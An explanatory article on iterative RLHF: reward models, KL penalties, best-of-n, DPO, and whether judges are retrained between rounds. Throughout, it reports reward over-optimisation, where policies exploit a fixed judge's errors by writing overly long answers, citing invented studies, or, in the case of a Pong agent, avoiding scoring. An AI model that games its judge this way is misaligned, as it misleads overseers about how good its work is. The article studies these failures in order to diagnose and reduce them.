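# Iterative alignment training and what goes wrong when the judge stays fixed

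## The training loop and its parts

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, let alone in the way people would like. Developers address this in a later stage called post-training, part of which relies on judgments of quality. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a person or another model judges which are better, and a training algorithm makes answers like the better ones more likely. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback no longer comes from humans. Developers then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training.

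When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can train on the result of that check. Other questions, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted, require judgment. Nobody can fully write down the standard for these judgments, so training has to use a proxy for it.

The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The judge scores or compares the answers. It can be people, a network trained to imitate their choices, or a language model instructed to grade them. A round is one cycle of generating answers, judging them and tuning the policy on the result.

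### One prompt through one round

Developers first train a policy on example answers so that it responds in roughly the right form. They then sample two answers from it to the same prompt, for example "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Answer A explains that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature and recommends the freezer. Answer B is friendlier and twice as long, but gives the common but mistaken explanation that the fridge dries the bread out. A person reads both and marks A as better. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that raters find comparing two answers easier than giving an absolute mark, which is why the data usually consists of comparisons.

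One label is worth little. Developers collect thousands and fit a reward model to them: typically a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers the first answer as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

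Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ averaged over the comparisons. The formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons don't determine whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another.

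Then comes the policy update. The aim is a policy $\pi$ whose answers score highly without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when the new one favours answers that the reference would almost never give. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing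 onto a single high-scoring answer.

The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between score and distance. The best solution of the objective has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so the reference policy's probabilities stay in place and the scores tilt them. Suppose the reward model puts A one point above B. With $\beta = 1$ the odds of A against B rise by a factor of about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ they rise by a factor of about 22,000. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the point of difference was deserved.

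### From judgments to a new policy

Reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout the update. The algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples a batch of answers from the current policy, scores each with the reward model and subtracts the KL term. It then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The next batch comes from the slightly changed policy, and a run may take thousands of such steps. Standard PPO needs a lot of memory because it holds the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a network that predicts scores in memory together. The reward model also gives only one score per answer, so the algorithm gets no direct information about which sentence was responsible for it.

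Best-of-n followed by fine-tuning is simpler. The policy produces $n$ answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and developers fine-tune the policy on the selected answers with the same loss they would use for human-written examples. Lambert calls this method rejection sampling and reports that successful uses have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Developers can select the best answer to each prompt, which keeps every prompt in the training set, or the highest-scoring answers overall, which can keep two answers to an easy prompt and none to a hard one. They can also skip the fine-tuning and show users the top-scoring answer, which leaves the weights unchanged.

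How far does best-of-n move from the policy that supplied the answers? Rank all possible answers to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's probability that lies at or below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ falls evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of the logarithm of that density is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$, so each doubling eventually adds only about 0.7. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the $n$, as is usual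 for long answers, but it can be far too high for short ones. If the only answers are "yes" and "no" and they are equally likely, best-of-n can at most make one of them certain. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula already gives 1.40 at $n = 10$.

According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of fine-tuning on the winners makes the policy only as good as the best of $n$ samples from its starting point, so further improvement requires more rounds. *BOND* (2024) repeats the process by training the policy to imitate the best of $n$ samples from an anchor model, then moving the anchor toward the policy. If each imitation were perfect and the judge never changed, two rounds with $n = 4$ would be equivalent to one round with $n = 16$.

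Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They turned the formula for $\pi^*$ around, so that the score of an answer becomes $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry comparison that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself,

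$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right),$$

which falls as the policy shifts probability towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have the largest effect on the update. DPO still depends on a judge, since somebody or something labelled the pairs, but the judge's work is over before tuning starts. In its basic form the method trains on a stored set of comparisons, and the policy's own new answers never enter.

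### What a round can renew

With any of these methods in the tuning step, the whole loop is short:

1. Pick a batch of prompts.
2. Sample answers from the current policy.
3. Keep the judge as it is, or retrain it on new labels for those answers.
4. Use the judge to score or compare the answers.
5. Choose the weights to start from and the reference policy for the KL penalty.
6. Tune the policy.
7. Make the result the current policy and go back to step 1.

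| Part | Fixed | Renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the same list every round | a new batch each round |
| Answers | a stored set | new samples from the latest policy |
| Judge | frozen after its own training | retrained between rounds, or changing along with the policy |
| Starting weights | the original model each time | the last round's policy, or a blend |
| Reference policy | the original model | the policy that started the round |

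The last two rows are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse. Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's weights, which halved their training time, but kept the original model as the reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes iterative DPO as typically also making the last policy the next reference, so any bias that policy picked up from noisy labels passes into the next objective.

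The choice of reference changes what the penalty restrains. Suppose the judge stays fixed and every round reaches its optimum. If the reference is always the original model, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ after any number of rounds. If the reference is updated to the latest policy each round, the penalty measures only the distance from the previous round's policy, and each round's tilt toward reward adds to the earlier ones, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) sets out. With a constant $\beta$, the policy after $K$ rounds is then proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{Kr/\beta}$, so five rounds at $\beta = 1$ produce the same policy as one round with a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.2$.

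### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, developers train the judge once, freeze it, and tune the policy against it in one long run until they decide to stop. This method is still in use. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a paper on multilingual post-training, describes a stage of reinforcement learning against a frozen judge, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that began the stage.

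Several training rounds against the same judge correct the model less than they seem to, because no round adds new information about what people prefer. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds, with 20,000 new prompts in each. The same reward model, used because fresh human labels were too expensive, ranked the answers every time, and the best and worst answer to each prompt became a pair for DPO. With DPO or best-of-n, a new round supplies fresh answers from the updated policy, whereas more passes over stored data fit the same target again. In reinforcement learning the answers are fresh at every step, so a boundary between rounds matters only if something else changes there, such as the prompts or the reference policy.

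When developers retrain the judge between rounds, each round adds new information about preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Developers sample two answers per prompt from the latest policy, collect preference labels for them, train a reward model, and optimise a policy against it. They retrain the reward model because tuning moves the policy away from the answers the old reward model was trained on. Developers still have to decide how much of the old data, judges and weights to carry over.

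Finally, a model can judge itself. The policy generates and ranks the answers, so each update to the policy also changes the judge, with no outside labels to correct either. But a self-judge can also be frozen, as in the control condition of *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), where the policy keeps training and producing fresh answers while a fixed evaluator labels them. Here that control counts as a frozen judge, even though the judge began as the policy.

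### Over-optimisation, drift and over-fitting

In all four arrangements, the policy trains on a proxy score, which comes from the judge in the loop. The gold score comes from the standard the judge is meant to represent, such as the considered opinion of the people who will use the model. Over-optimisation is further training that raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls. Drift is an unintended change in the policy that accumulates because each round builds on the outputs or weights of the last. Over-fitting is a gain that appears on the judge, prompts or test used for selection but not on fresh ones.

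A team training a cooking assistant over five rounds could run into over-optimisation, drift and over-fitting. The over-optimisation starts with a reward model that learned from comparisons in which the more thorough answer usually won, so it scores longer answers higher. By the fifth round the assistant answers a question about boiling an egg with a full page. Its scores are the highest yet, but cooks who compare the versions prefer the answers from round two. The assistant also drifts towards metric units. Units don't affect the reward model's scores, but the winning answers in round one happened to give quantities in grams slightly more often than the policy did. Round two sampled from a policy that already leaned towards grams, later rounds happened to push the same way, and the assistant has now stopped mentioning cups. Finally, the team saved twenty versions during training and released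 the one that did best on a fixed list of a hundred questions, by four points. The lead vanishes on a hundred new questions because the team over-fitted its choice to the fixed list.

These problems need different remedies. New questions expose the false four-point lead, but the page-long egg recipe will keep scoring well if the same reward model marks the answers. Lambert makes much the same distinction. In over-fitting, the training and test figures measure the same task on different data, while in over-optimisation the policy really has improved at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. A perfect judge would stop the page-long egg recipe. It might not bring back the missing cups, if cooks have no preference between the units in any single answer and mind only that one of them has disappeared.

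## The argument for collecting fresh judgments each round

Real judges learn from a limited set of answers, and tuning changes which answers the policy gives. Developers who retrain the judge between rounds rely on an argument with five premises:

1. Tuning moves the policy towards answers unlike those the judge learned from.
2. The judge is least reliable on those answers.
3. Sampling from the current policy puts new labels there.
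4. The new labels make the judge more accurate where it matters.
5. A better judge yields a better policy, whose answers are better material for the next round.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how fast the problem can develop. Suppose the original model cites a scientific study in one of every 10,000 answers, and the reward model scores those answers one point above the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, that lead multiplies the odds of citing a study by about 22,000, so the tuned policy cites one in 69% of its answers. If the reward model was trained on 20,000 comparisons of the original model's answers, only about four of those 40,000 answers cited a study, too few for it to learn the difference between a real study and an invented one. The same number of comparisons from the tuned policy would include about 27,500 answers that cite a study.

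### Pong with an outdated judge

The argument predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained against it, and new clips came from the agent's current behavior. People supplied labels fastest at the start, and the rate fell by about half when training time doubled. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and still let it adapt as the agent reached new situations.

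In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. They attributed this to changes in the situations the agent met during training, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true goal. A likely reason is that a beginner at Pong loses most points, so early clips show many lost points and few won.

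Human error can't explain the result, because the labels in this test came from a program that compared clips by their actual game score. The agents had roughly the usual budget of 5,500 labels, but those labels came from the wrong stage of play.

### How unfamiliar the answers become

Language models also move far from their starting point during tuning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. In those training runs, the average ratio between an answer's new probability and its original one exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out. Data from another model may be no closer to the tuned model's own answers.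 Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

These large figures can come from modest changes to each token, the word fragment that a model writes at each step, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes about 28% more likely, the whole answer becomes $e^{25}$ times more likely. A large KL divergence therefore shows that the policy has changed, but not that its answers are unfamiliar to the judge. They might be ordinary answers that the original model gave less often.

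Measuring a judge's reliability requires looking at its own errors. Anthropic's reward models for helpfulness predicted fairly accurately how often crowdworkers would prefer one answer to another, within the range of scores in their data. The predictions became unreliable when training pushed scores much higher. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers scored highly. They gave three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two highly scored answers usually have similar scores. Fresh labels directly address only the shortage of good answers in the data.

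They then tested what happens when a policy trains against such a judge. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular errors. The test can miss errors that both models share, and there are probably some, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and the same kinds of answers.

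The team trained its final reward model on every batch of comparisons it had collected. On test comparisons, the model picked the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time for answers from the original model, 70% for answers selected by best-of-n, and 67% for answers from the later, tuned policies. It had trained on all three kinds of answer, so unfamiliarity can't account for the whole decline, although it had seen the fewest comparisons from the tuned policies. Bai and colleagues concluded that better answers are harder to rank. The judge is least reliable on the answers the policy ends up producing, but collecting more labels would not fully solve that problem.

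### Putting labels where the policy has gone

Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers talk to it, and asked them to choose between two replies at each turn. It then combined the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. It repeated this cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks. By the end it had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the original model, 52,000 from a version that usually showed the best of 16 answers, and 22,000 from the tuned policies. The final reward model gave the newest answers the highest scores on average, so the new labels did cover the high-scoring range, where there had been few before.

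Samples from the current policy may still lack variety, because tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers. Bai and colleagues worried that each new batch would be less varied than the last. They partly addressed this by deploying several versions of the model at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

The worry that tuning makes a model's answers too similar was justified for some prompts. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave successive versions of Meta's open chat model ten factual and ten creative prompts, and sampled 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Tuned versions kept much of their variety on prompts such as "write a poem" but gave nearly the same answer to factual questions even at high temperatures. This is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, raters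 have to choose between two copies of the same mistake, and their choice gives the judge no information about that mistake.

The instructions to raters matter too. For harmlessness, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and choose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Using newer policies under the same instructions could not have supplied the missing examples, because each conversation would still have followed the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best reply instead.

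### Exploring as well as exploiting

The theory of online preference learning explains why variety matters. Ye and colleagues first considered a developer with $n$ stored comparisons and no chance to collect more. They measured a policy by how often it would win against its strongest rival, after adjusting for KL penalties. For a cautious algorithm that allows for errors in the learned preferences, they proved that the shortfall from the best policy is at most

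$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $c$ depends on the number of candidate preference models and the required confidence. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how badly a preference model that fits the stored comparisons could still misjudge the best policy's answers. If $C$ is 10,000 times larger, the developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Ye and colleagues took the huge probability ratios in real training as a sign that $C$ "probably explodes" in practice.

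A developer who can request new labels can also choose which answers to label. Labelling only the current policy's answers would miss better answers that the policy never gives. If it never recommends freezing bread, for example, no rater can report that freezing is the better advice. The online algorithm therefore pairs answers from two policies. The main agent, which is the best policy according to all labels so far, exploits what those labels show. The other policy, which Ye and colleagues call the enhancer, explores by giving answers whose comparison with the main agent's is most uncertain.

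The proof depends on a limit to how often new answers can be surprising. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the possible prediction error on the two policies of round $t$, relative to the error on the labels collected before it. For a given family of preference models, the sum of $\min(1,\Gamma_t^2)$ over all rounds can't exceed a number $d$. If the developer runs at least $2d$ rounds, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(1,\Gamma_t^2)\;\le\;\frac{d}{T}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}.$$

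At least one round must be at or below the average. In that round, the old labels were a good guide to the new answers, and with enough labels per round the main agent was close to the best policy. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many labels per round. The theorem guarantees a good policy somewhere in the sequence, but not that each round improves on the last. The algorithm ends by using a validation set to choose among all the main agents.

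The guarantee also assumes that the true preferences belong to the family under consideration, that they stay the same, and that the developer can find the exact best policy for any learned preferences. Nobody has a formula for a neural network's uncertainty, so developers use substitutes. Ye and colleagues paired an ordinary answer with the best of four. Dong and colleagues sampled at two temperatures, paired the best answer with the worst, and regarded Anthropic's mixture of versions as the same kind of exploration. These methods easily produce contrasting answers, but best-of-n selection favours answers that the judge already scores highly and may never pick a good answer that the judge scores too low.

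Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also backfire. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three, and sent people the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. One possible reason is that settling a disagreement doesn't always change the policy. For example, the reward models may disagree about which of two bad answers is worse. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) aim queries at the uncertain reward differences that matter for improving the policy. In a simplified model with a fixed set of options, they proved that the total shortfall over $T$ queries grows no faster than order $T^{(b+1)/(b+2)}$, where $b>0$ is a setting that balances reward against distribution shift. With $b=1$, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$,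 so halving the bound takes eight times as many queries.

Collecting fresh judgments may greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy continually as choices arrived, and used the reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty to guide exploration. With Gemma models, their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. They expect a million labels to match a billion, but this is an extrapolation. The method also adds a small positive nudge to each training signal, so exploration may not account for all of the measured gain.

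Continual updating also makes it less clear what counts as a round. Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks in 2022, and Meta produced five successive versions in 2023. By 2025, Lambert was describing many rounds as normal for leading models. In the design of Asghari and colleagues, each new batch of choices can change both the judge and the policy, so rounds have no natural boundary.

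### Whether the new labels improve the judge

Fresh labels can improve a judge only if they are good. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. If raters also preferred answers that cite invented studies, the 27,500 new examples in the earlier calculation would make the reward model worse by strengthening its preference for citations, whether or not the studies exist.

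The best early evidence that fresh labels are more useful than old ones comes from a controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers had clearly preferred the policies from the weekly procedure to earlier ones, but the later policies also drew on about 20% more data and used better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two reward models on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original model. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original model, best-of-n selection and the tuned policies. They then tuned one policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy tuned against the reward model trained on mixed data.

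The amount of data can't explain that result, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the mixture helped. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n selection, which produces better answers without tuning the policy. Bai and colleagues also thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project. If so, later labels could be better regardless of which policy wrote the answers.

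The updated judge still predicted considerably higher crowdworker ratings for the later policies than they received. Bai and colleagues traced the gap to several causes, and a significant part came from a difference between the training and test conversations. During training, the reward model scored a single reply at the end of an existing conversation, but in the crowdworkers' tests the competing models had also written every previous reply. When the researchers scored the test conversations, the gap shrank.

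Another possible cause is the model's assumption that score differences add up. If one policy leads a second by two points and the second leads a third by two, the model predicts an 88% preference for the leader in each comparison and a 98% preference for the first over the third. People's actual choices may not follow this pattern. The remaining cause is error in judging the tuned policy's answers, which fresh labels are meant to fix. Collecting new answers to old prompts would not fix the mismatch in conversations.

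### From a better judge to a better policy

Several teams have seen policies improve over successive rounds. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues asked people to give tower-building instructions to agents in a simulated playroom. They collected 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned by imitation, gathered human feedback on them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. Then they collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the process. Each agent did better than the last, and the one from the second round scored higher than humans on the task. They describe such reward models as "local", meaning useful only near the current policy. But the second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, so the experiment can't separate the value of fresh feedback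 from the value of more feedback.

Meta ran the process on a larger scale. Touvron and colleagues collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. They kept the reward model up to date by gathering preferences on the latest models' answers before each new round of tuning. They called the resulting policies RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They fine-tuned on the highest-scoring samples for most of the sequence and added PPO towards the end.

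The policy's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when the judge had no part in the training. The reward models used in training scored the policy above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, gave the final version a smaller lead, though still a win rate above 60%. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, preferred the largest model to ChatGPT on 36% and called 31.5% a tie, which leaves ChatGPT ahead on about a third. Touvron and colleagues also checked whether their reward models' scores increasingly diverged from those of a more general one trained on public data. They found no such divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but they had no run with a frozen judge for comparison. Later controlled tests, such as those of Wolf and colleagues, addressed that omission.

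RLHF-V3 was also worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhymed. Up to that point, each version had trained only on samples from the one before it. The reward models had been improving as labels came in, so a worse judge is an unlikely explanation. A judge can select only from the samples it is given, and if few of the previous version's winning samples rhymed well, the next version had little to learn from. For later versions, the team mixed in the best samples from all earlier rounds. They say this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but give no figures.

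This makes the last premise the weakest of the five. Touvron and colleagues argue that, everything else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Everything else is seldom equal in an iterated process, because each round also changes the training answers, their variety and often the prompts. The judge's accuracy is also an average over test comparisons, whereas tuning favors the highest-scoring answers, including those that score well because of the judge's remaining mistakes. The second half of the premise is even weaker, because a policy that has improved on average can supply worse material for the next round if it has stopped producing some kinds of good answer.

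A policy can also improve when its judge does not. Dong and colleagues kept the same reward model for all three rounds, and their policy reached a 31.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model. Ordinary DPO on stored comparisons reached 22.5%. Ye and colleagues, who started from a different model, retrained their preference model each round, using a language model in place of human raters. They reached 17.7%, against 9.4% for the best offline method, but their online method chose among four answers per prompt while the offline methods had two. Neither group compared a retrained judge with a frozen one on the same fresh answers, so some of the benefit that developers credit to new judgments may come from the new answers alone.

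## What makes a later judge more accurate, and whether accuracy is enough

"More accurate" can mean three things in a later round. The judge may agree more often with the true preference about the current policy's answers. The pass mark may rise, so that an answer needs a higher score from the same judge to enter the training data. Or a different judge may be used, such as a larger model or one with better help. The case for fresh judgments depends on the first meaning. A higher pass mark doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, and a stronger judge helps only if it is also better at judging the current policy's answers.

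### Raising the pass mark or replacing the judge

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) trained a machine translation policy using a frozen reward model. In a "Grow" step, the policy translated each sentence many times. In the "Improve" steps that followed, they fine-tuned the policy on the translations that scored above a threshold, which they raised from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. On German-to-English translation, the average score rose from 70.9 out of 100 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two.

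Human raters preferred every version of ReST to supervised training, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They rated the version with one Grow step highest, even though reward model scores kept rising with more Grow steps. Gulcehre and colleagues thought the shift in the policy's answers caused this mismatch, and proposed retraining the reward model between Grow steps.

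Purely random errors would have done less harm. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as true quality does. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, and an answer that scores four points above is two points better. A stricter pass mark would still improve the quality of the accepted answers, but only by half as much as it raised their scores.

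Some developers have replaced the judge altogether. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 dropped numerical reward models and have the policy grade answers against a rubric. Kimi K3's developers use a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament. Neither team reports whether the judge's confidence matches how often it is right.

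A judge can also get better help during its own training. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a reward model learns from critiques written by people. To test whether this helps the policy, *EnGRICH* trains four copies of the same small model for 100 steps on the same prompts, each against a different frozen reward model. Any difference between the four policies must then come from the judge or from chance variation between runs.

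### Better on the test set, worse on current answers

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge that scores higher on this measure can be worse for training a policy. The researchers trained five reward models from the same starting point, using a large public reward model to supply the "true" preferences. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons used answers from the policy they would later judge. The rest used answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

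| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Variance of scores on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

A developer who trusted the UltraFeedback test would pick the reward model that is worst at judging this policy.

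The same thing can happen over time. Suppose that answers get better with length up to 200 words and worse beyond that, and that the reward model is so simple that it can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The original policy writes 50 to 150 words. Training on more comparisons of its answers strengthens the "longer is better" rule and raises the reward model's test accuracy on such answers. Once tuning has pushed the answers past 250 words, the rule ranks every pair of them wrongly.

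Real reward models are far more flexible, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that the problem remains as long as the model can't represent the true preferences exactly. The best fit to the first policy's answers is then generally not the best fit to a later policy's answers, even with unlimited comparisons. The paper proposed reweighting the old comparisons so that a pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely to produce it, which requires no new labels. On a summarisation task with a small model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to the larger reward model that supplied the gold score.

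Much of that gain may have little to do with the judge. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6%, updating the reference policy for the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that had become $e^{25}$ times more likely therefore counted for at most 2.5% more. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answer that the old comparisons don't contain.

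### Why later rounds need a sharper judge

A judge also faces a harder task when the policy's answers become more alike. Let the quality of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and let the judge's score be the quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$. The highest of four draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score leads the average by $1.03\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$. Only a share $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of that lead is quality, and the rest is lucky error. The average gain in quality from best-of-four is therefore

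$$1.03\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}.$$

In the same model, the judge ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(s/\tau)$.

| Spread of quality $s$ | Judge noise $\tau$ | Gain from best-of-four | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 100% |

When the spread in answer quality halves, the judge's accuracy falls by ten points even though the judge is no noisier. This may explain why Bai and colleagues saw test accuracy fall on better answers. Halving the noise brings accuracy back to 75% but restores only half the original gain. Even a perfect judge can't restore all of it, because the answers now differ less in quality. With the noise halved, developers would need to draw about 32 answers per prompt instead of four to match the original gain of 0.73.

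Selection itself narrows the spread, though slowly when the judge is noisy. With $s=\tau=1$ and a policy that imitates the winners perfectly, $s$ falls to about 0.86 after one round and to 0.5 after about seven. Harder prompts can widen the spread again. The calculation also assumes new random errors in every round, whereas a frozen judge makes the same mistake whenever it scores the same answer.

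### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a commercial programme that retrained its judge throughout. The team developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025.

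In each cycle, the team sampled conversations with recent versions, filtered them for safety and privacy, and removed near-duplicates. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team trained reward models on the comparisons collected so far and used them to select good replies from several candidates. It then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on those replies and other data, used DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and finished with reinforcement learning against the reward model.

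The outside check was a week-long randomised test on real users, comparing the new version with the one in service. "Breadth" measured how regularly people engaged with the characters, and "depth" measured how much they engaged when they did. User behaviour gave the team a measure that didn't come from the reward model, though longer chats aren't necessarily better for users.

Seven of the eight versions after launch increased both breadth and depth, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Better judging doesn't account for all the progress, since the team also added features such as image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test. The model also got worse at difficult mathematics. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark, compared with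 68.0% for the Llama model it came from.

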